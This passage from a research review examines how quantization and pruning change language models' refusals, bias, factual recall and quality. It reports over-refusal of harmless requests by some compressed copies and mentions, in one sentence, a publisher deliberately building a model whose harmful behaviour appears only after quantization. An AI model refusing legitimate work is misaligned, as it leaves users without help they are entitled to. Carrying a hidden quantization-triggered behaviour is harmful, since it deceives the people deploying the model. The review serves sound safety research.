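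Quantization can also break the chat format. Kaya quantized Qwen2.5-3B to MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. In 10.5 percent of its replies to harmless prompts, the quantized model went on to write the user's next message. None of the other number formats Kaya checked had this fault.

Sometimes the conversion fails. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a perplexity about 11,000 times that of the original model, measured on the original's own replies, while a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B made with the same tools worked normally. A perplexity check would catch a failure that severe but might miss a milder one. Kadadekar's results are therefore good evidence about 11 particular files but weaker evidence about AWQ and GPTQ in general. Kaya also notes that a publisher can deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after someone quantizes it.

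### Refusals can rise as well as fall

Research has produced mixed results. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that quantized models stayed more trustworthy than pruned ones, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it for cases where 4-bit quantization preserved or improved trustworthiness. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) argued that perplexity is a poor guide to a compressed model's safety. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reported that 8-bit weights and activations maintained safety but 4-bit weights tended to reduce it, by 10.5 percent for Llama 3.

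Kaya's study, from November 2026, is the most careful test of why the direction of the effect varies. It quantized three small models to 4 bits using round-to-nearest, in groups of 64 weights. One test gave each model 562 harmful requests with the start of a compliant reply already written, and checked whether the model would continue it. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge rated the 4-bit copy's answers as harmful or compliant.

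| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise and Llama's fall were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B's rise was larger when measured with human labels, at 19.4 points, but with a wide interval of 6 to 33. In the first test, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of requests for the 8-bit copies, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, as they also do in tests of accuracy.

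To test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect, Kaya compared the compressed copies with models whose weights contained errors of the same size in a shuffled or random pattern. On average, refusals changed very little in these controls. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the direction of the estimated change, and doubling the error made the change larger. Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the specific rounding error, not on its size alone.

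Individual controls still varied widely, ranging for Llama from 7.3 points fewer harmful answers to 6.5 points more. Many patterns of error therefore seem able to push refusals a few points either way, and the real copies may not be very unusual. Each 4-bit copy has its own pattern, so two copies of the same model can move in different directions. Perplexity is little help in detecting these shifts. With half the rounding error, Llama's perplexity on the parent's harmless replies rose by only about 0.5 percent, but the model answered 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts.

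The results of Li, Huang and colleagues look different when refusals gained after compression are counted as well as those lost. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, compressing the models either to 4 bits with bitsandbytes or by removing 20 percent of the weights with magnitude pruning. They concluded that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", but their main safety measure counts only lost refusals. Subtracting these from the total number of flips between refusing and complying gives the number gained.

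| Model | 4-bit: lost | 4-bit: gained | Pruned: lost | Pruned: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

At 4 bits, total refusals fell in only one of the six models, by 3 requests. The lost refusals matter for those requests, but they do not show that the copies refuse less overall. The phrase list also makes every figure in the table less certain.

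Several other studies found little loss. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs*, Gemma-7B's rate of safe replies stayed within 1 point of the original model's under AWQ, GPTQ and two 8-bit methods. With AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 83.3 to 80.6 percent, but about half of that drop came from invalid replies, and the standard deviation was around 3 points. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied precision and the randomness of sampling together. Kaya cites it among audits that found either little change at 4 bits or, in some models, an increase in refusals.

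Rounding the activations may be riskier. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports a consistent loss of safety across ten models. It tested seven methods of approximating activations, and quantization was only one of the types covered.

### Larger models and compressed conversations

There is much less evidence on large models. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that, on two sets of requests, quantization raised attack success by 3.0 and 4.4 points for a 7-billion-weight model and lowered it by 2.0 and 0.7 points for a 13-billion-weight model. The paper attributes this to the larger model's spare capacity, but differences this small between two models could easily be due to chance.

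Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models of up to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They compressed the stored conversation (the KV cache), so their results do not show how storing the weights less precisely would affect models of that size. No single bit width was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent.

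The table gives refusal rates, in percent, on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column shows how many of the requests the parent refused were answered by the 4-bit version.

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Parent's refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
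| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 | 15.8 |

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* does not show a steady decline in refusals as precision falls. Llama refused more requests at 3 bits than at 16, then far fewer at 2. Mixtral refused slightly more requests overall at 4 bits than before compression, although it stopped refusing about a sixth of those it had originally refused. All five models lost many refusals at 2 bits, but the refusal rate alone does not distinguish harmful answers from broken text.

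### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. As Chhabra and Khalili explain, researchers find it by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtracting the average activations:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Both averages come from the same layer and the same token position. Shifting the activations along $r$ makes the model more or less likely to refuse. To see whether compression has changed the direction, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the parent's $r$ and the copy's $r'$:

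$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Chhabra and Khalili measured it for two Llama chat models:

| Compression | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 0.902 |
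| Wanda, calibrated on refused requests | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | – |

They argue that this explains why earlier studies found quantized models safer than pruned ones, but their attack results do not fit this explanation well. In both Llama models, calibrating Wanda on refused requests moved the direction further than calibrating it on ordinary instructions, but it also made the pruned copy more resistant to the jailbreak test. They reported attack success only for pruned copies, so the study does not link the quantized copies' high cosines to how often those copies refused.

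Some of the low cosines may also reflect where the researchers took the activations. The procedure selects the most effective layer and token position separately for each copy, and it selected a different layer or token position for four of the five pruned copies. Both stayed the same for the fifth, which had a cosine of 0.902.

Kadadekar found a cosine above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had lost more than 50 points on refusals. This is possible because the cosine measures only an angle. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction is above 6, and this activation averages 10 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. If compression lowers every activation by 5, the difference between the averages is still 10 and the cosine is still 1. But harmful prompts now average 5, so the model answers many of them.

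Measuring how far the activations have moved along the direction helps only a little. Kaya found the expected drop in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more likely to continue harmful replies, but the drop was nearly as large in several other copies whose behaviour had not changed.

The wording of refusals was more informative in Kadadekar's study. Compressed copies that had lost refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this and related features flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar set the score's cutoffs using the same copies, so the score might do worse on others.

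### Refusing too much

A compressed copy may refuse more harmful requests because it refuses more requests of every kind, so a higher refusal rate does not necessarily make it safer. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B answered fewer jailbreak prompts than the original model, but it also refused 15.2 percent of harmless requests written in a similar style, up from 9.5 percent. It had not become better at distinguishing the jailbreak prompts from the harmless requests. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests hardly changed.

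Qwen3-4B, by contrast, refused fewer harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks after compression, with the rate falling from 21.0 to 12.4 percent. It also answered harmful ones more often, by 3.8 percentage points, though that increase is statistically uncertain. The compressed model might serve users with legitimate questions better than the original.

Pruning can make a model safer if it targets particular weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collected safe and unsafe replies from a model and used a version of the Wanda score to find weights that contributed much more to the unsafe ones. They removed these weights in stages, up to about 3 percent of the total, and compared several possible sequences along the way. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful requests, the percentage of harmless requests refused, and a quality score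 from MT-Bench.

| Model | Unsafe, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

The pruned models gave far fewer unsafe replies, but the 7B model refused nearly half of the harmless requests. All four lost about a point of quality, which is more than many 4-bit copies lose. Removing 3 percent of the weights saves almost no memory, so the pruning serves as a safety treatment rather than as compression. In the "before" figures for Mistral-7B, 8-bit quantization by itself changed both rates by only about 2 points.

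Si and colleagues also tried removing the same share of weights uniformly in one pass. Unsafe replies fell only to 11.2 percent, over-refusal rose to 36.3 percent, and the quality score dropped to 2.70. The choice of which weights to remove therefore mattered much more than the number removed.

### Bias

On bias tests too, individual answers change much more than average scores. Rath and Maliakkal report that Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks. Up to 21 percent of answers flipped between biased and unbiased, while the overall bias scores changed by only −1.1 to +1.6 percent. Answers the model was very uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, as the margin account predicts.

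Changes in bias can also cancel out between groups of people. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. After 3-bit quantization with OmniQuant, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the stereotype rose by about 6 points on the examples about men and fell by about 4 on those about women, so the overall score barely changed. When ShortGPT removed 15 percent of the layers, the preference rose by about 7 points on the examples about men and fell by about 9 on those about women.

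The figures for single groups are less certain. Under 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, the same model's stereotyped preference for the word "secretary" fell by 53 points, while the overall score fell by 2. On BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes, a pruned Qwen3-8B gave 37.5 points more stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome, but the confidence interval runs from −17 to +74, which includes zero. Wu and colleagues also chose the most affected groups after seeing the results, and among many small groups a few will show large changes by chance.

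Pruning has produced larger overall changes, but they have no simple relationship to quality. Rath and Maliakkal used Wanda to remove 50 or 70 percent of the weights from three models, then tested them on the BBQ questions whose correct answer is that it's impossible to know. A model guessing at random would choose the stereotyped answer 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Rise in perplexity, 50% | Stereotyped answers, parent | At 50% | At 70% |
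|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.5% | 28% | 52% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 28% | 15% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33% |

At 50 percent sparsity, the only model that became more biased was the one whose perplexity rose least. Mistral's 52 percent is well above the 33 percent expected from guessing, so the pruned model favoured the stereotype. Gemma scored 33 percent at the higher sparsity, which is what a model that had lost the ability to answer would score by guessing.

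Rath and Maliakkal found that models compressed to 70 percent sparsity gave a stereotyped answer in at least one of five runs on 48 to 59 percent of the questions for which the parent had never given one. They describe these as new biases, but the figure cannot separate a learned prejudice from random answers. A model that guessed independently each time would give at least one stereotyped answer in five runs on 87 percent of the questions.

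## How much of the damage can careful compression avoid?

Much of the damage at 2 and 3 bits comes from the compression method rather than the small size itself. A better method can keep a model usable where a common one makes it unusable, though the model still loses many facts. At 4 bits, the common methods usually score closer together, so choosing a better one avoids less damage.

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison for factual recall. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 2 bits with four methods and tested each copy on PopQA, where the parent model answers 26.0 percent of the questions correctly. The AQLM copy answered 12.3 percent correctly, while the GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant copies answered at most 1.9 percent. The choice of method therefore determined whether the 2-bit copy could recall much at all, but even the AQLM copy lost more than half of the parent's score.

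AQLM's advantage disappears at higher bit widths. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the parent scores 7.13.

| Method | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 8.45 | 10.04 | 1,613 |
| AWQ | 7.52 | 9.49 | 94,354 |
| OmniQuant | 7.57 | 9.49 | 671 |
| AQLM | 8.45 | 11.32 | 11.57 |

At 3 bits, AQLM was the worst of the four methods and hardly better than at 2 bits. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) introduced AQLM and reported that it beat earlier methods on Llama 2 from 2 to 4 bits. The weak 3-bit result may therefore come from the settings Wu and colleagues used, or from the newer model.

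Kim and colleagues compared seven methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, and also found that the methods differed much more at 2 bits than at 4. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests ranged from 65.6 to 67.1 percent at 4 bits. At 2 bits, GPTQ scored 35.7 percent, about the same as guessing, while their own method, DASH-Q, scored 56.5 percent. DASH-Q uses only the size of each input, which avoids GPTQ's noisy estimates of how the inputs vary together. But its "2-bit" copy takes about 3 bits per weight, because every group of 32 weights also has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset.

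### Learned codebooks

An ordinary 2-bit grid gives each weight a choice of four evenly spaced values. Eight neighbouring weights therefore have $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible combinations, all fixed in advance, and many of them are of little use to the model.

AQLM can compress eight weights together by replacing them with a position in a codebook, a table of 65,536 lists of eight numbers. The position takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight, the same as the grid. But AQLM learns the lists from the model, so it can put more of them where groups of weights are common and where errors would do the most harm.

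The software can also add lists from several smaller codebooks. If a list in the first codebook begins 0.30, −0.10 and a list in the second begins 0.02, 0.05, their sum begins 0.32, −0.05. Two codebooks of 256 lists each still give 65,536 sums, and the two positions still take 16 bits, but the software stores only 512 lists.

To build the codebooks, AQLM clusters the groups of weights and uses each cluster's centre as a list in the first codebook. It then clusters the remaining errors to start the next codebook. After that, it alternates between choosing the best lists for each group and adjusting the lists, using calibration text to reduce the same error in each layer's output that GPTQ tries to reduce. It also tunes several layers together.

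These methods take storage and time. A codebook of 65,536 lists at 16 bits per number adds half a bit per weight to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (2026) reports that AQLM took about 38 hours on one data-centre processor to compress a Polish model with 11 billion weights to an average of about 2.4 bits per weight. DASH-Q took just over a minute to compress a model with 8 billion weights.

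### How quantization-aware training works

Post-training methods have to start from weights that the model learned at higher precision. In quantization-aware training, the model learns with rounded weights:

1. The software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight.
2. For each batch of text, it rounds the weights to the grid and runs the model with the rounded values.
3. It measures the error in the model's predictions, called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each rounded weight changed slightly. These slopes are the gradients.
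4. It uses the gradients to adjust the high-precision weights, then returns to step 2.
5. At the end, it rounds the weights one last time and discards the high-precision copy.

Rounding gets in the way of step 4. For a grid with step $s$, the rounded weight is

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s),$$

which is a staircase. A tiny change in $w$ almost never changes $\hat{w}$, so the true gradient with respect to $w$ is zero nearly everywhere and the weight would never move. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the staircase as a straight line with a slope of 1:

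$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{w}}.$$

Keeping a high-precision copy of a weight lets small updates add up until they change the rounded value. For example, if the rounding step is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. If a larger weight would lower the loss and each update adds 0.004 to the high-precision copy, the first two updates leave the rounded weight at 0.3, but the third brings the copy to 0.352, which rounds to 0.4.

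In the experiments with invented biographies, training at 4 bits preserved far more knowledge than rounding after training. But quantization-aware training doesn't always produce a better copy. *QUASAR* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3.5-4B in the Q4_0 format by how often their first choice of token matches the original model's. Plain round-to-nearest matched 89.0 percent of the time, and a published quantization-aware copy, trained to imitate the original, matched 88.4 percent of the time. A copy made with an importance matrix and no additional training reached 90.4 percent, with slightly more bits per weight. The training method that *QUASAR* proposes reached 91.3 percent.

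### What developers report about their own 4-bit models

Several developers now release models that they trained for low precision, but their reports rarely show what the low precision cost.

The broadest tests are in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both models are mixtures of experts, and OpenAI did the later stages of training with the expert weights in MXFP4, at about 4.25 bits each. The card reports tests of factual recall, using SimpleQA and a set of questions about people, and tests of bias and of responses to disallowed requests and jailbreaks. But it compares the models with other OpenAI models, so the results don't show whether a 16-bit version would recall facts more accurately or refuse more reliably.

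Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a 2025 model whose expert weights went through quantization-aware training at 4 bits. Moonshot AI ran every benchmark at that precision, so the scores apply to the model people download. The tests cover reasoning, coding, web search and writing, and some involve hundreds of tool calls. None of them measures refusals or consistency in a long conversation, and there is no comparison with a 16-bit version.

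Google makes stronger claims with less evidence. Its *Gemma 3 QAT* page says the quantized models have similar quality to the 16-bit models and use a third of the memory. In June 2026, Google announced 4-bit versions in *Gemma 4 QAT models* and said they had higher quality than models compressed with ordinary post-training quantization, but gave no scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that quantization shrinks the 31-billion-weight model from 64.0 to 19.2 GB, but its main benchmark tables have no separate scores for the quantized version.

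Jang and colleagues found that the share of wrong tool calls nearly doubled in a 4-bit copy of Gemma-4-31B made with AWQ. Their result doesn't show whether Google's own 4-bit version has the same fault.

### Keeping sensitive weights at higher precision

Most of these releases use mixed precision, which uses more bits for the parts of a model where errors do the most harm. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's 4-bit conversion excludes the attention layers, the embeddings, the output head, and the router that picks experts for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking keeps those parts at 16 bits, along with its dense layers and the experts that every token uses. DeepSeek's 2026 release uses 4 bits for the experts that the router picks and 8 for most of the remaining weights.

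Protecting the attention layers and embeddings from compression adds little to the size of a large mixture-of-experts model. In gpt-oss-120b, they hold 2.1 billion of the 117 billion weights, and storing them at 16 bits instead of 4.25 adds about 3 GB to a 65 GB file. Small models have less room for this protection. In Gemma 4 E2B, which is made for phones, the embeddings hold 2.7 billion weights and the language model's other matrices hold only 1.9 billion. Google's phone format compresses the embeddings too, and mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

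Protecting a few weights can't make up for a poor method at very low precision. In the 2-bit tests by Kim and colleagues, a method called OWQ kept the most sensitive channels at higher precision and corrected the rest much as GPTQ does. It scored 42.5 percent, better than GPTQ's 35.7 but well below DASH-Q's 56.5.

### No recipe works for every model

The best combination of method, settings and calibration text differs from model to model. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent a library of 21 compression methods and let it build and test combinations for up to 64 GPU-hours for each model and precision. The system scored each candidate within minutes by measuring the candidate's KL divergence from the original model on reasoning text that the original model had written.

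On Qwen3.5-9B, AWQ was 5.1 points more accurate than GPTQ at 4 bits but 12.3 points less accurate at 3 bits. The effect of calibration text was also hard to predict. At 4 bits, switching to text generated by the parent model lowered the KL divergence of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 30 percent but raised that of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

The table shows average accuracy at 3 bits on mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. GSQ learns how to round each weight.

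| Model | 16-bit | AWQ | GSQ | QDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.2 | 15.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.8 | 35.8 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45.6 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 40.0 |

A careful method avoided most of the damage AWQ caused, but after the search these three models still scored 4 to 7 points below their parent models. At 4 bits, where there was less damage to avoid, QDA beat the best published recipe by an average of 0.9 points.

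The search also showed why a low KL divergence isn't enough. The candidate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B whose divergence had fallen by 30 percent hit the length limit on 12 of 191 long answers, compared with 3 for the parent. Most of the 12 were coding answers that got stuck repeating the same debugging steps. If both models answered the same problems, McNemar's statistic is at least 5.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent then trained this mid-search candidate on 1,200 of the quantized model's own long answers, and the finished copy beat the best published recipe by 1.3 points.

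KL divergence on the parent's text misses this kind of failure because the copy never receives its own mistakes as input. The agent's rounding code for the Llama model initially gave the scales a gradient of zero, the problem that the straight-through estimator solves, but the agent found and fixed the error.

Li and colleagues did not test factual recall from memory, refusals or conversations, so their recipes may have side effects that their benchmarks can't detect. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found one such side effect when they gave 4-bit models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason in the language of the question. One of the methods, AutoRound, uses gradients to learn whether to round each weight up or down. The table shows the percentage-point change from the parent model, first in accuracy and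 then in how often the model reasoned in the question's language.

| Method, 4-bit | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | −3.4 / −5.4 | −2.3 / +4.3 |
| AWQ | −2.5 / −3.8 | −2.4 / +2.0 |
| AutoRound | −0.8 / −6.8 | −1.1 / −0.2 |

AutoRound preserved the most accuracy in both models but was the worst at keeping their reasoning in the language of the problem. The two results may be connected, because a model can gain accuracy by switching to a language it knows better. When the uncompressed DeepSeek model moved from easy to medium problems in Telugu, its accuracy rose from 23 to 42 percent while the share of its reasoning in Telugu fell from 99 to 12 percent. The averages also depend heavily on a few languages, so the ranking could change if different languages were tested.

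### Protecting refusals

Compression can also be designed to preserve safety behaviour, but few studies measure the trade-offs. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) builds on probe pruning, which chooses new channels to skip for each batch of prompts. Probe pruning runs a small sample of the input a few layers ahead to see which channels matter. The paper adds a check that compares the activity in those channels with records from harmful and harmless prompts. If the activity looks more like the harmful records, the method keeps the channels that harmful prompts activate most, since these probably include those involved in refusing.

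With 30 percent of its channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57 percent of the test prompts with this protection, 38 percent with ordinary probe pruning and 32 percent with random pruning. The protected model still accepted about a quarter of the requests it should have refused. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain over ordinary probe pruning was only 13 percent. The paper also reports the accuracy of ordinary probe pruning inconsistently, as 57.5 percent in the text and 62.4 percent in the table.

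Patel and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute but reported no scores for general knowledge or writing, so the loss in quality is unknown. Si and colleagues did measure quality when they pruned weights linked to unsafe replies. Their models lost about one point out of ten on MT-Bench and refused more harmless requests. Adding refusals to the calibration text takes less work and helped in Chhabra and Khalili's pruning tests, but they tried it on only two Llama models.

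### A larger model at few bits or a smaller one at more?

Someone with about 10 GB of memory can run a 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits or an 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits. Which is better depends on the task and on how good the two models were before compression.

*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights at 4, 8 and 16 bits, using GPTQ. On difficult science questions, the larger models at 4 bits were generally the most accurate for the memory they used, but on competition mathematics, smaller models at higher precision did better. The table sets these mathematics results beside other pairs that need similar amounts of memory.

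| Larger model, fewer bits | Smaller model, more bits | Test | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 4-bit (9.3 GB) | Qwen3-8B, 8-bit (8.9 GB) | Competition mathematics | Smaller |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit (18.0 GB) | Qwen3-14B, 8-bit (15.5 GB) | Competition mathematics | Smaller |
| 9B model, 4-bit (6.5 GB) | 4B model, 16-bit (about 8 GB) | Data-engineering tasks | Larger |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit (53.6 GB) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit (61.8 GB) | Questions about patient records | Smaller |
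| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K (about 3 GB) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 16-bit (about 3 GB) | Defining rare words | Equal |

The data-engineering result comes from *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), where the 9-billion-weight model completed 80.0 percent of the tasks at 4 bits and 81.3 percent at 16 bits. Quantization lowered its score so little that its larger size determined the outcome of the comparison.

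The tests on patient records show that the choice of model can matter more than size or precision. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports 92.1 percent accuracy for the 4-bit Llama and 95.1 percent for the newer 16-bit Qwen model. At 4 bits, the Qwen model still scored 94.1 percent and needed only 20.5 GB. The Llama model scored only 65.1 percent at 8 bits, far below its 4-bit score, which suggests a fault in that 8-bit method.

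Only the last row of the table, from *Saying, Not Knowing*, measures recall from memory. Both Qwen2.5 models defined 87 percent of the rare words correctly, so the larger model had lost its advantage on that test at under 4 bits. The biography experiments suggest a similar limit, because an 8-bit model stored more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many weights. The larger 4-bit model did better on the science questions in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, but those questions are multiple choice and test reasoning as well as knowledge. None of these studies compares refusals, personas or consistency at equal memory.

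*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that with quantization-aware training, which prepares a model for low precision, a fixed amount of weight memory was generally better used for more weights with fewer bits each. It also found that learned quantization levels worked better than evenly spaced ones at low precision. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the best bit width falls as developers use more computation for training. These findings can help a developer plan a new model, but a user who rounds a finished 16-bit model to 2 bits can't expect the same result.

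A memory limit has to cover the conversation as well as the weights. At 4 bits, the weights of Qwen3-4B take 2.5 GB, but the KV cache for 32,000 tokens takes another 4.4 GB. For long conversations, compressing the weights further therefore saves a smaller share of total memory than the file sizes suggest.
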